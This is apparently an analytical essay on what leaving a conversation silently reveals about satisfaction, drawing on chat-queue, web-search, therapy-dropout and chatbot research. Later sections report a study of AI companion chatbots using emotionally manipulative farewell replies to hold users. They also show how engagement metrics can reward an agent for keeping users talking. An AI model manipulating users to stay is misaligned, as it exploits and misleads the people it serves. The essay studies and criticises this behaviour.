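They also treat loyalty differently. In the game, it means only that the citizen stays and carries on as before, which people may do because they have no choice. Their example is East Germany, where citizens had mostly put up with the communist regime, and most observers thought the regime was stable and did not much depend on them. In May 1989 the border between Hungary and Austria opened, which gave East Germans a way out for the first time since 1961. Protesters were soon on the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and their grievances very likely predated the opening.

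In East Germany, easier exit led to more voice, which did not fit Hirschman's original view that more of one meant less of the other. In 1993 he accepted that the relationship was more complicated. The threshold formula shows how both patterns can occur. A better exit option raises A, which makes complaining less worthwhile, but it can also raise p, because the organisation now has something to lose. A government that sees thousands of people leaving has good reason to listen to those who remain. A large shop is unlikely to notice one customer closing a chat, so in most support conversations the effect on A is probably larger.

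Clark and colleagues count neglect as a form of exit, since people who neglect a relationship accept the loss and put in less effort. That simplifies their game, but for conversation data it is better to keep disengagement and exit separate, because the agent can still ask a disengaged customer whether the answer helped.

### How much silence changes the odds

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Here, it gives the chance that a user is satisfied once we know that the user left silently:

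P(satisfied | silent) = P(silent | satisfied) × P(satisfied) / P(silent)

A hypothetical service has 1,000 users, half of them satisfied. If 90% of the satisfied users and 60% of the dissatisfied users leave silently, there are 750 silent exits, 450 by satisfied users and 300 by dissatisfied ones. A user who leaves silently is therefore 60% likely to be satisfied, compared with 50% for all users. The company would misclassify 300 users if it counted every silent exit as resolved, and 450 if it counted every one as a failure.

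What matters is how much more often satisfied people leave silently than dissatisfied people do. In this example the ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, so silence multiplies the odds of satisfaction by 1.5, from 1:1 to 3:2. Other rates give quite different results:

| Satisfied among all users | Silent exits among the satisfied | Silent exits among the dissatisfied | Satisfied among silent leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
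| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% | 86% |

Silence is good evidence that a user is satisfied if nearly everyone with a problem complains, but it is evidence of dissatisfaction if satisfied users usually say thank you and dissatisfied ones usually leave without a word. In the last row, 86% of the silent users are satisfied, but so are 80% of all users, so silence raises the estimate by only six points.

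Making it harder to complain moves a service from the second row to the third, as the earlier threshold shows. With B = 10, A = 4 and c = 2, dissatisfied users leave silently if they think a complaint has less than a one-third chance of working. If the company hides its contact form and c doubles to 4, the threshold rises to two thirds. If 60% of dissatisfied users put their chances below one third and 90% put them below two thirds, the share who leave silently rises from 60% to 90%. Total silent exits rise from 750 to 900, and we can no longer infer anything from silence about whether a user is satisfied.

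All these figures are invented. A company can't get the real ones from its chat logs, because the logs don't show which silent users were satisfied. It would have to contact some of the people who left and ask whether they were satisfied.

### From firms and states to conversations

Hirschman's ideas have proved hard to test even in the settings he wrote about. In their review *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), Keith Dowding and colleagues judged the results so far "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original insight was. They thought the scheme was more complex than it looked, and that researchers needed to separate different aspects of exit, voice and loyalty before testing how these are related. Conversations need at least one more distinction, between leaving the chat, leaving the dispute and leaving the company, because doing one doesn't mean doing the others. For example,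 a buyer who closes the chat window may telephone an hour later.

The most obvious difference is that leaving a chat takes almost no effort. Emigrating takes months and changing jobs takes weeks, so people who do either probably have a reason, but someone who closes a chat window may simply be bored or interrupted. This is a good argument against treating every silent exit as a protest, but it doesn't make silence a sign of satisfaction. If 200 of the 1,000 users in the earlier example, half of them satisfied, are interrupted at random and leave silently, then 460 of the 800 silent users are satisfied, which is 57.5%, down from 60%. Interruptions move the figure towards the 50% of all users who are satisfied, so they make silence less informative without favouring either reading.

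Leaving can also send a message, particularly when the other side notices and loses something. An interviewer will almost certainly notice a guest walking out on air, and a supplier may learn more from a large customer cancelling a contract than from a year of polite complaints. Watching who leaves works better for cancelled subscriptions than for chats, because the company loses nothing at the time when someone silently leaves a chat. Under Intercom's rules, that exit can even count as a resolution that the company pays for. Any loss turns up later in the company's sales, where nobody may connect it with the conversation. Even a visible exit usually comes without reasons, as with the "walk away" button in the jersey dispute.

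Someone who writes once to a shop's AI agent has no attachment to the agent and perhaps none to the shop, so loyalty, Hirschman's main reason for staying to argue, may not apply. In *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988) propose that how employees respond to falling job satisfaction depends on how satisfied they were before, how much they have invested and how good their alternatives are. A first-time customer has invested almost nothing and can quickly find another shop, so they will probably leave silently if the answer is no good.

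People don't need to feel affection to use voice, though. The citizen in Clark and colleagues' game complains when they stand to gain from it, and a buyer who is owed $90 may write five messages to a shop they never want to use again. In conversations between people with strong attachments, such as partners or family members, a person may stay silent out of loyalty, hoping that things will improve.

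Finally, people may not think like this at all. Hardly anyone in a chat window estimates p and multiplies it by B − A. Clark and colleagues allow for people who leave or stay without ever considering a complaint, because it would not occur to them that they could change anything. Such a person behaves like someone with a p of zero, so the formula correctly predicts that they will leave silently, but for the wrong reason. Making complaints easier may do little for these people, so an agent would have to ask them directly whether anything is still wrong.

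## Conversations that stop without a closing

A company needs to know that customers have left a conversation before it can ask them whether anything is still wrong. In a text chat, the agent often can't tell whether a customer has left or is still reading the answer, because the customer is silent in both cases.

### Four paths through a chat queue

Castellanos and colleagues distinguish four paths that customers can take when they wait in a chat queue for a human agent:

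| Path | What the customer does | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Served | Exchanges messages with the agent | Customer messages after the agent joins |
| Served in one exchange | Types a question in the queue, reads the agent's answer and writes nothing more | A question, then only agent messages |
| Recorded exit | Closes the app while waiting | The time of departure |
| Silent exit | Types a question in the queue and leaves without closing the app | A question, then only agent messages |

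Reading the transcript can help separate customers who left silently from those served in one exchange, but an agent may type a complete answer to somebody who left ten minutes earlier. Companies apparently count both groups as served, which makes the service look better than it is.

Even a correct label would not show whether the customer's problem was solved. A customer who read the agent's only answer may have found it useless, while one who left the queue may have fixed the problem alone or phoned instead. The researchers mention agents who waste effort on such problems.

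### How many silent customers had left

The researchers counted the uncertain conversations at 17 Western companies, whose chat centres handled between about 23,000 and 740,000 conversations a month. The uncertain share ranged from 3% to 70% and averaged 22%. This range is an upper bound on the share of customers who leave silently, because some of these customers had read an answer. The paper's main text describes it that way, but the abstract presents it as the share itself. Recorded exits were much rarer, at 0.1% to 10.1%.

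The researchers examined about 333,000 conversations from May 2017 at one American telecommunications company to find out how many of the uncertain customers had left. Agents had clearly served 70.5% of the customers, 5.1% had closed the app, and 24.4% were uncertain. The researchers read 650 of the uncertain conversations and judged that 308 were silent exits and that in the other 342 the customer had been served in one exchange.

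They then trained a classifier to make the same judgement from the words in the chat, the customer's wait and the time the agent spent. Customers who left silently had typically written with more urgency. The classifier labelled 51.8% of the uncertain conversations as silent exits, which is 12.6% of all conversations. With the recorded exits included, 17.7% of customers left the queue, more than three times the company's figure of 5.1%. Of those who left, 71.3% did so silently.

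These figures are probably slightly too high. In a test on 138 conversations, the classifier recognised 85% of the silent exits but also mislabelled 24% of the served customers. If x is the true share of silent exits among uncertain conversations, the classifier should flag

0.85x + 0.24(1 − x)

of them. Setting this equal to 51.8% gives an x of about 46%, close to the 47% that the researchers found by reading. Silent exits would then make up about 69% of all exits from the queue instead of 71.3%, so the main finding hardly changes. It does depend on the researchers' reading of the transcripts, since nobody asked the customers whether they had still been there.

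Because the company missed the silent exits, it also believed that customers who gave up had waited 7.3 minutes on average, but the figure rises to 15.9 minutes when silent exits are included. Company policy required agents to message an unresponsive customer at least twice more, ten minutes apart. The researchers estimate that chats with absent customers took up 15.3% of the agents' capacity, mostly because the chats stayed open for so long.

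### Estimating patience without knowing who left

The researchers also wanted to know customers' patience, meaning how long they are willing to wait before giving up. Suppose an agent becomes free after a customer has waited 12 minutes. The customer's patience is more than 12 minutes if they are still there and less than 12 minutes if they have silently left. If it is unclear whether they left, their patience could be either. Their exact patience is known only if they close the app.

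The researchers handled this with expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing the missing information and re-estimating the quantities of interest. They assumed that a waiting customer is equally likely to give up in any minute, at a rate θ, so that average patience is 1/θ. The method has four steps:

1. Give each uncertain customer a starting probability of having left, which can be random.
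2. Split each uncertain customer according to that probability. Someone with a 30% chance of having left counts as 0.3 of a silent exit and 0.7 of a served customer. Then find the θ that best fits all the waits.
3. Use the new θ to update each uncertain customer's probability of having left. For someone whose agent arrived after U minutes, it is 1 − e^(−θU).
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

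The second step also estimates the fraction of exits in which the person closes the app, by dividing the number of recorded exits by that number plus the expected number of silent exits.

The method gave an average patience of 81 minutes for the telecommunications company. The researchers compared this figure with those from simpler treatments of the same uncertain conversations. The table gives two figures where they tried two older formulas.

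| Treatment of uncertain conversations | Average patience (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Count all as served | 166 or 188 |
| Count all as exits | 28 or 13 |
| Use the classifier's labels | 69 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 81 |
| Use a sample with labels assigned by hand | 82 |

Counting every silent customer as served at least doubled the estimate, and counting them all as exits cut it by about two thirds or more. The company's automatic message told customers to go on with their day while they waited, which may explain why their average patience was as long as 81 minutes.

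The close match with the hand-labelled sample is encouraging, but it doesn't test the assumption that customers give up at a constant rate, because the estimate from that sample makes the same assumption. The researchers say they have no evidence for another assumption, that whether a customer closes the app on leaving is unrelated to the length of the wait.

The method is less suitable for judging individual conversations. With an average patience of 81 minutes, the formula in the third step gives a 12% chance that a customer who waited ten minutes had left, and a 52% chance for one who waited an hour. It does not account for what the customer wrote, or for the fact that most served customers reply to the agent, which makes a missing reply stronger evidence of an exit than the wait alone. The researchers judged 47% of the uncertain conversations they read to be silent exits, but the formula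 reaches 47% only after a wait of about 52 minutes, and the average wait was 8.3 minutes.

A company could remove much of this uncertainty by not letting customers type in the queue. Every served customer would then have to explain the problem to the agent, so a customer who never wrote anything must have left. The researchers advise against this because customers who typed more than one word while waiting were 2.9 times as patient as the others, and because agents would have to spend longer on each chat. The correlation doesn't establish that typing makes customers more patient, since people who care more about an answer may both write more and wait longer.

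### When the company closes the chat

Sometimes a conversation stops even though the customer wanted to continue. A customer who leaves to look for an order number may come back to find that the system has closed the chat. The system closed 27.3% of the food-delivery chats that Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov examined.

The data had no customer identifiers, so the researchers could not find such cases by checking who came back. Instead, they searched for chats that opened with a complaint about an earlier one, such as being "cut off", and found 436. They could match 96 of these to a particular chat in the previous hour by comparing details such as the topic, the location and the stage of the service.

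Apart from these 96 and the 5,145 chats with an explicit sign of success, the researchers could not classify any of the 70,662 chats. The unclassified share is therefore 93%. (The paper gives 86%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

The researchers used positive-unlabelled learning to estimate how many chats had closed too early. These methods are for data in which some cases are known to be positive (here, chats that closed too early) and the rest could be positive or negative.

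Suppose 200 out of 1,000 chats closed too early, but we know about only 10 of them. We train a classifier to predict which chats are among the known ones. If it works well, it gives an early closure a score of about 5%, because only 5% of early closures are known. Its average score over all 1,000 chats is 1%, because 10 of them are known. Dividing 1% by 5% gives 20%, the true share of chats that closed too early. In practice we don't know the 5%, but we can estimate it by holding some known cases out of training and checking their scores.

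In the food-delivery data, the known early closures scored about 0.7% on average, which suggests that the researchers had identified fewer than one in a hundred early closures. This led to an estimate that 19% of chats had closed too early. The standard error was 5.6 percentage points, which implies a conventional 95% interval of about 8% to 30%.

That interval covers only random error. The method assumes that the 96 known cases are a random sample of all early closures, which is doubtful because they include only customers who came back within an hour, blamed the system and gave enough detail for a match. They exclude anyone who was cut off and ordered dinner elsewhere instead of coming back.

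The calculation also depends on early closures being clearly recognisable from the data. If even a perfect classifier could assign a typical early closure only a 50% probability of being early, the known cases would score half as high as they should and the estimate would be twice the true share, which would then be closer to 10% than 19%. If the 19% is right and the system made all these closures, about 70% of its automatic closures came too early. The safest conclusion is that early closures far outnumber the 436 complaints, which amount to 0.6% of chats.

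### Timing and text as signs of an ending

Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov also tested whether software can detect in real time that a chat has finished. Some models used only the timing of messages. In a Hawkes process, for example, each message raises the expected rate of further messages, and this increase fades over time. Others were neural networks that used features such as message length. They also tested three language models. They trained DistilBERT for the task but only prompted Phi-3 and Llama-3 with a question.

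The Hawkes process predicted well whether anyone would write in the next minute, and it needed very little computation. It was much worse at telling a completed chat from one that had closed too early. As the silence after the last message grows, the model assigns a higher probability to the chat being over. This is a mistake when the customer was cut off, but the model can't distinguish that case from a finished chat because the silence is the same.

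DistilBERT did best at this task. For chats that had closed too early, it estimated a nearly 90% probability that the conversation was unfinished. The prompted models did poorly, but they date from 2024, so their results may not apply to current models.

DistilBERT had an advantage, though, because the researchers had labelled chats as successful when the customer ended with words such as "thank you", and a model that reads the text can learn to detect those words. The training and test data also came from only 96 chats of each kind. The result shows that the model can separate clear successes from known early closures, but not that it could sort the 65,421 chats in between, most of which presumably lack such clear signs.

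The researchers combined the two approaches by using the Hawkes process to monitor the chat and running DistilBERT only when the expected rate of messages fell below a threshold. The best version ran DistilBERT 3.6 times per chat on average and was more accurate than running it after every message.

### Premature departure from text counselling

Xu, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting premature departure in online text-based counseling using logic-based pattern matching*, point out that users may drop out of text counselling sessions without a clear closure more readily than out of face-to-face ones. They warn that this may indicate heightened risk, or dissatisfaction with the service or the counsellor. They developed a set of logic-based rules to detect such departures systematically.

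A logic-based rule combines conditions that a program can check in the text. For example, a simple rule might count a session as complete if both people say goodbye, and as a premature departure if the counsellor asks "Are you still there?" and gets no reply. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it classified a session as it did, which is harder with a trained classifier. But a list of phrases will miss an unusual farewell, such as "gtg mum's home".

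*Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, a study of how users' sentiment develops during sessions, uses Xu and colleagues' rules. It defines a departure as premature if the user ends the session abruptly, without indicating that they mean to leave or agreeing with the counsellor to stop.

A departure is premature if the person leaves without indicating that they are going, whether or not they got help. Somebody who writes "this isn't helping, I'm going" has therefore not departed prematurely, but somebody who gets the number of a local clinic and closes the window to call it has, even though the session may have given them exactly what they needed. A counselling service still has good reason to follow up an abrupt departure, because overlooking a person in danger is far worse than sending an unnecessary message. But it shouldn't report the number of abrupt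 departures as the number of people it failed.

### When "ok thanks" means no

A polite closing can be misleading too. Suppose a buyer asks for a refund on a pair of shoes, and the agent explains that the shop doesn't refund worn ones. The buyer writes "ok thanks" and leaves. The buyer may accept the policy, or may just have given up on getting the refund. The second case is false assent, in which a person seems to agree but still has the grievance.

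The food-delivery study would count this chat as a success, along with one in which the agent asks "Do you need any further help today?" and the customer says no. But a buyer who has just been refused a refund can truthfully say no, because they want nothing else from this agent. The study excluded chats that were followed within an hour by a matched complaint about being cut off. That exclusion does not catch such cases, because a customer who chose to end the chat has no reason to make that complaint.

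As with silence, the value of a "thanks" as evidence that a problem was solved depends on how often buyers with unsolved problems also say it. Suppose that 60 of 100 buyers had their problem solved and half of them say thanks. If 8 of the other 40 also say it, 30 of the 38 thanks, or 79%, come from buyers with a solved problem. If 20 of the 40 say it out of politeness, the share falls to 60%, the same as among all buyers.

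The message before the "thanks" can help separate these cases. A buyer who reads "I have refunded $90 to your card" has something to be thankful for, while one who reads "our policy doesn't allow this" mostly has a reason to stop asking. The agent can also ask a more specific question, such as "Does that settle the problem with the shoes?" Some buyers will still say yes to be polite, but their answer will at least be about the problem they raised.

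Short answers are also weak evidence of disengagement. A customer who goes from full sentences to "ok" and "fine" may have given up, or may be typing while doing something else. A change from the person's earlier style is probably more informative than a short message alone, and research on chatbots gives this some support.

### Inferring satisfaction from chatbot logs

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction with ChatGPT from what the user wrote next. The English data consisted of 107 conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a response.

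The models were not much better than chance at ranking dissatisfied messages above the others. Random guessing would score 17.8% on the measure used, and the best score was 33.2%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message. Some detection methods improved considerably when also given the user's previous message for comparison, which suggests that changes in style can be a clue. This improvement did not appear in the smaller Polish, Spanish and Japanese datasets.

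The examples show why the task is hard. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, received them and then wrote "5 more". The user had marked the response as dissatisfying, even though the follow-up looks like interest. Saito and colleagues also found messages with very similar content that users had labelled differently.

A method that relies on the user's next message to judge each response cannot judge the last response in a conversation, because no message follows it. If a bad answer makes a user leave, the data contain no reaction to it. The results therefore describe dissatisfied users who kept writing, and dissatisfaction may be easier or harder to detect among those who left.

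A language model can score the last response by predicting what the user would think of it. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach. The model reads the conversation up to and including a response, along with a summary of how the same user rated earlier conversations, and predicts the user's rating from 1 to 5. The paper compares these predictions with 6,474 real ratings from 90 users, who had asked a chatbot in Chinese for help with recipes, gifts, travel or learning a skill.

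This method doesn't need a reply, so it can treat the last response like any other. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the users' own ratings, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for language models without the user's history. The predictions still account for only about 13% of the variation in ratings, so they are a poor substitute for asking users. The method also needs past ratings, which a shop would not have for a first-time customer. Even a perfect prediction of how someone rates a travel plan would not show whether the hotel turned out to have a room.

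Some systems treat leaving a conversation as negative feedback. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) describe an Amazon tool that searches the logs of AI agents for errors in their instructions and reference material. The tool classes "session abandonment" as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, in the same category as a thumbs-down. A user who found the answer and closed the window could therefore be flagged as dissatisfied.

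This is less of a problem in a tool for finding errors than in a performance report. A false alarm uses some computing and perhaps a reviewer's time, and the tool can recommend taking no action. But a silent exit gives the tool little evidence, because it traces an error by comparing the agent's response with the user's correction. Zhao and colleagues tested the tool on 75 synthetic records and designed 60 of them to contain dissatisfaction, so the test can't show how often real users who leave are dissatisfied.

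### Customers who cancel and customers who drift away

The same difficulty arises when people leave a whole service. Marketing researchers distinguish overt churn, where a customer formally ends the relationship (for example, by cancelling an account), from silent churn, where the customer just starts ignoring the company. *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye* examines both at a daily-deals website and a performing arts organisation.

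The study uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each customer is in a state the company can't observe, such as engaged or inactive, and may move between states over time. The company sees only behaviour, such as opening an email, that is more likely in some states than in others. The model uses a customer's sequence of actions to estimate which state they are probably in, so it can identify somebody who has probably left even though their account is still open.

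Customers who cancelled had tended to interact with the company more than others. A customer who opens every email may therefore be more likely to cancel, though a manager would probably take the activity as a sign of loyalty. The study also found many silent churners, who lost interest very early, rarely did anything and almost never cancelled. The two groups responded very differently to the company's messages, so an email that keeps one kind of customer may not keep the other.

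These relationships can last for months or years, so the pattern may not hold for a five-minute chat. The finding still shows the risk of learning only from declared exits. A company that surveys only the people who cancel will hear mainly from customers who paid attention until they left, and from very few who lost interest early.

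## Leaving because the need has been met

Someone who asks a shop when it closes, reads "6 p.m." and leaves the chat has no reason to write more. A company that counted every silent exit as a failure would misclassify this one. Researchers in web search and psychotherapy have found enough exits of this kind to question treating departure as a bad sign.

### Good abandonment in web search

Many search users find the answer on the results page itself and leave without clicking anything. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009), a paper from Google, calls this good abandonment because the page meets the user's need without a click or a reworded search. For example, somebody who types "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate and leave. Search engines have long treated a click as a sign that a result was probably useful and leaving without one as a sign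 that the results were probably poor, so they could mistake good abandonment for failure.

The researchers drew 3,600 abandoned searches from Google's logs for a week in autumn 2008. A search counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. The logs didn't show what users had wanted, so the researchers read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The table gives the share of abandoned searches that they thought such a page could, or might, have answered.

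| | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

The researchers meant these figures as upper bounds, because the page a user actually saw may not have had the answer. Google's results for "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", for instance, didn't give the fare. They then checked the real pages and judged that the need had clearly or possibly been met in 70% of the answerable phone searches and 56% of the answerable computer searches.

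Even the upper bounds are uncertain, since nobody asked the users. One of the researchers searched for "iupui" on his phone while watching a basketball game with a team called IUPUI. The researchers would normally have classified this as a search for the university's website, which a results page can't replace. But he only wanted to know the university's name, which was on the results page.

Newer research uses recordings of whole search sessions instead of guessing from the query. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had trained judges review video and other evidence of each step people took on a search service that increasingly answers questions on the results page. The judges rated 1,008 of 1,895 searches without a click (53.2%) as successful and 6.5% of searches with a click as unsuccessful. Counting every search without a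 click as a failure would therefore misclassify 1,008 of them, while counting every one as a success would misclassify the other 887. The sample deliberately overrepresents difficult sessions, so 53.2% is not an estimate for ordinary searches.

The researchers then trained a model to separate the two groups. It used signs such as how long the user stayed on the page, how far they scrolled and whether they reworded the search in a way that suggested a struggle. It correctly labelled 68% of the searches without a click, compared with 45% for an earlier rule. About a third were still mislabelled, even with scrolling data that a chat log rarely contains. Like the model, the judges were inferring success from behaviour.

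The distinction can change a business decision. In one experiment with a new way of ranking results, clicks went up but the model's estimate of good abandonment went down. Judged by clicks alone, the change looked like a clear improvement. With both figures, the team saw a trade-off and investigated further before launching it.

### Sessions that end after an AI summary

Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used a month of browsing data from 900 American adults. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

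We would expect this if the summaries often answered the question. But Pew counted a session as over when the user left the browser for five seconds or more, which would include somebody who got up to answer the door. Google was also much more likely to show a summary for questions and long queries, so the searches with summaries differed from those without.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and found that the difference remained after they controlled for the type of query and each user's habits. They don't claim that the summaries caused it. Their model also complicates the idea that people left because they had an answer. For most searches, the odds of the session ending were about 60% higher when a summary appeared, but for otherwise similar searches that began with a question word, they were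 only about 20% higher. If summaries ended sessions mainly by answering questions, the gap should probably be larger for questions. But Google was already answering many questions on the results page before it had AI summaries, which may explain the smaller gap.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives better evidence of cause because it reports a randomized experiment. About 1,000 people installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid Google's AI summaries from 374 of them, chosen at random, and left the page unchanged for a control group of 396. Among searches that triggered a summary, 72% led to no click on an ordinary result when people could see the summary, and 54% when they couldn't. Yet the two groups rated their search experience similarly, including how easily they found information.

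The summaries thus removed the click from about 18 in every 100 of these searches. Those 18 would count as additional failures or additional successes, depending on how a measure treats a missing click, although users reported neither a better nor a worse experience. The survey may have missed a small change in either direction, because it covered two weeks of searching as a whole and only about 42% of searches triggered a summary.

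### Patients who stop treatment after improving

According to the good-enough level model, people stay in therapy until they feel well enough and then leave, so those who improve fastest attend the fewest sessions. Dropping out can therefore be a good outcome, though therapists usually see it as a bad one. In the rival dose-effect model, each session helps a little less than the one before, but anyone who leaves early still misses some benefit. In one trial of a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 42% of clients didn't finish, and their progress fitted neither model.

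Szafranski, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *High rates of PTSD treatment dropout*, looked at the symptoms of 53 women who had started treatment in two PTSD trials and left before the last session. By their last measurement, 20 of them (37.7%) had recovered or clearly improved, 28 had not changed much and 5 had got worse.

These figures leave out 23 women who quit after a single session, because the trials measured symptoms only at the start and at even-numbered sessions. If none of the 23 had improved, the share would fall to 20 out of 76, or 26%. The women who improved had attended more sessions than the others, so those who left very early were less likely to have improved than those who left later.

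Whether somebody counts as a dropout can depend on the rules of the trial. Szafranski and colleagues describe an earlier study by Galovski and colleagues in which the number of sessions was flexible. In that study, 58% of the people who completed treatment had recovered enough to finish before the twelfth session, and the researchers called them early responders. If they had left at the same point in a trial with a fixed course of twelve sessions, they would have counted as dropouts.

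Symptom scores can show that a patient had improved by the time she left, but not whether that was why she left. In *'I Just Stopped Going'*, O'Keeffe, Martin and colleagues (2019) interviewed 32 adolescents with depression about why they had stopped therapy without their therapist's agreement, and also interviewed most of the therapists. Some adolescents had found the therapy unhelpful, and others had lives too unstable to keep attending. The remaining 31% said they had got what they needed. Another 17 adolescents at the same site had dropped out but weren't interviewed, and they may have been less satisfied.

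*Understanding and preventing nonadherence and treatment dropout in adolescents and young adults*, a review, reports that adolescents who dropped out after getting what they needed were doing better at nine months than the other dropouts, and that their therapists had not seemed worried when they left. But the therapists of dissatisfied adolescents seemed unaware of the adolescents' criticisms. Therapists can apparently miss unspoken dissatisfaction even after hours with a patient, just as support agents can after two messages.

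Improvement at the time of leaving may also be temporary or incomplete. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavior Therapy as a Prequel to Face-To-Face Therapy* reports on 99 clients who took an online course before seeing a therapist. After the online course, 11 of the 43 clients who would later drop out were in recovery (26%), compared with 11 of the 56 who would complete treatment (20%). When they left the service, 7 of the dropouts (16%) and 26 of the completers (46%) were in recovery. If the service had taken its last measurement after the online course, the dropouts would have appeared to be doing at least as well as the completers.

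In a much larger group of clients, described in *Disentangling the Therapist Effect*, those who dropped out had improved by 0.56 standard deviations after an average of 5.3 sessions, compared with 0.80 after 8.2 sessions for clients overall. Dropouts therefore often benefit, but less than others on average, and in some trials they have worse symptoms than the people who stay.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

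If developers treat every exit as a failure, they have a reason to build systems that make leaving harder. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when people try to leave chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support.

They first searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg". They found one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot (an early chatbot), 11.5% of those with the wellness app Flourish and 11.8% of those from an earlier study of loneliness. The share rose with the number of messages and passed 50% in the longest conversations. People may become more polite as they become more involved, though a phrase like "bye" is also more likely to appear somewhere in a longer conversation. Since most conversations had no farewell, even with chatbots built for company,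 a missing goodbye is weak evidence of whether the user was satisfied.

The researchers then tested how six popular apps reply to a farewell. They had the language model GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with the app's chatbot and say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. Some of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, while others suggested that the chatbot would suffer or described it physically holding the user back.

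To test such replies, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and left within about 16 seconds. When the chatbot answered "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Four other manipulative replies had smaller effects, averaging 0.93 to 1.59 messages.

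People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led some people to write back after the other replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Counting messages would make all of these people look more engaged.

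The goodbyes were part of a paid task, so the experiment doesn't show how long these replies would keep someone who needed to be somewhere else. A second experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship.

Complaints and cancellations may not reveal the problem. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm raised the average from 46 to 74 out of 100. But the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, didn't significantly raise the average or make people more likely to criticise the app to others.

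### The cost of penalising exit

Penalising an agent when users leave can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent solves the problem for 60 of 100 users, and its developers score it by how many users are still talking five minutes later. If 10% of the users with a solved problem stay that long, and 50% of the others do, the score is 6 + 20 = 26. Solving ten more problems lowers the score to 7 + 15 = 22. If the agent instead still solves 60 problems but learns to keep half of those users talking, the score rises to 30 + 20 = 50, and the agent has wasted the time of 24 more people.

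De Freitas and colleagues did not establish that the apps had learned their replies in this way. The replies could have come from training, from developers' instructions or by accident. The differences between apps also don't closely match their financial incentives, since Chai earns money from advertising but had the lowest share of manipulative replies among the five. Flourish does show that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

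OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as the company's main measure of success and puts more weight on whether users leave having done what they came for. It adds that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked". This is a better aim than keeping people talking, but it is harder to measure, and the statement gives no method for telling users who have finished from users who have given up.

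OpenAI treats people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But under its billing rules, Intercom cancels an assumed resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. A person who comes back with a new question about their lab results may have found the first explanation useful, while one who asks the same question again probably didn't. Somebody who needed only one explanation may never come back, and a measure based on returning would miss that success.

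The same announcement introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A user who wants to stop because the conversation wasn't helpful has no accurate button to press, so a click on "This was helpful" would be weak evidence of resolution.

### Leaving to protect oneself

Sometimes leaving is the best choice even though the dispute is still open. Suppose a buyer and a private seller are arguing over $60 for a broken phone, and the seller threatens to publish the buyer's address. The buyer blocks the seller and gives up on the money. The dispute isn't resolved, but staying in the conversation would probably have been worse.

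Counting this exit as a success would hide both the lost money and the threat. Counting it only as a failure would give a mediator a better score for talking the buyer into staying, even though that would expose them to more abuse. It is more accurate to record both that the dispute is unresolved and that the buyer left after a threat. The messages before the exit often show the threat, even when the buyer leaves without saying anything.

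People can find it hard to leave a conversation, even with a chatbot they have used for only 15 minutes. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, after the chatbot wrote that it was grabbing the user's arm, about a third of the people who wrote back objected. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" But 43.5% answered politely, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening. Another participant said on Reddit that the chatbot's farewell had reminded them of a former partner who threatened suicide if they left.

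The chatbot could not hurt anyone, so these reactions are only indirect evidence about abusive exchanges between people. They suggest that a person may keep replying out of politeness when they would be better off leaving, and a system that penalises exit would add to that pressure. A platform can make leaving easier by letting the buyer block the seller while its staff continue with the refund claim.

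## Disputes that are dropped

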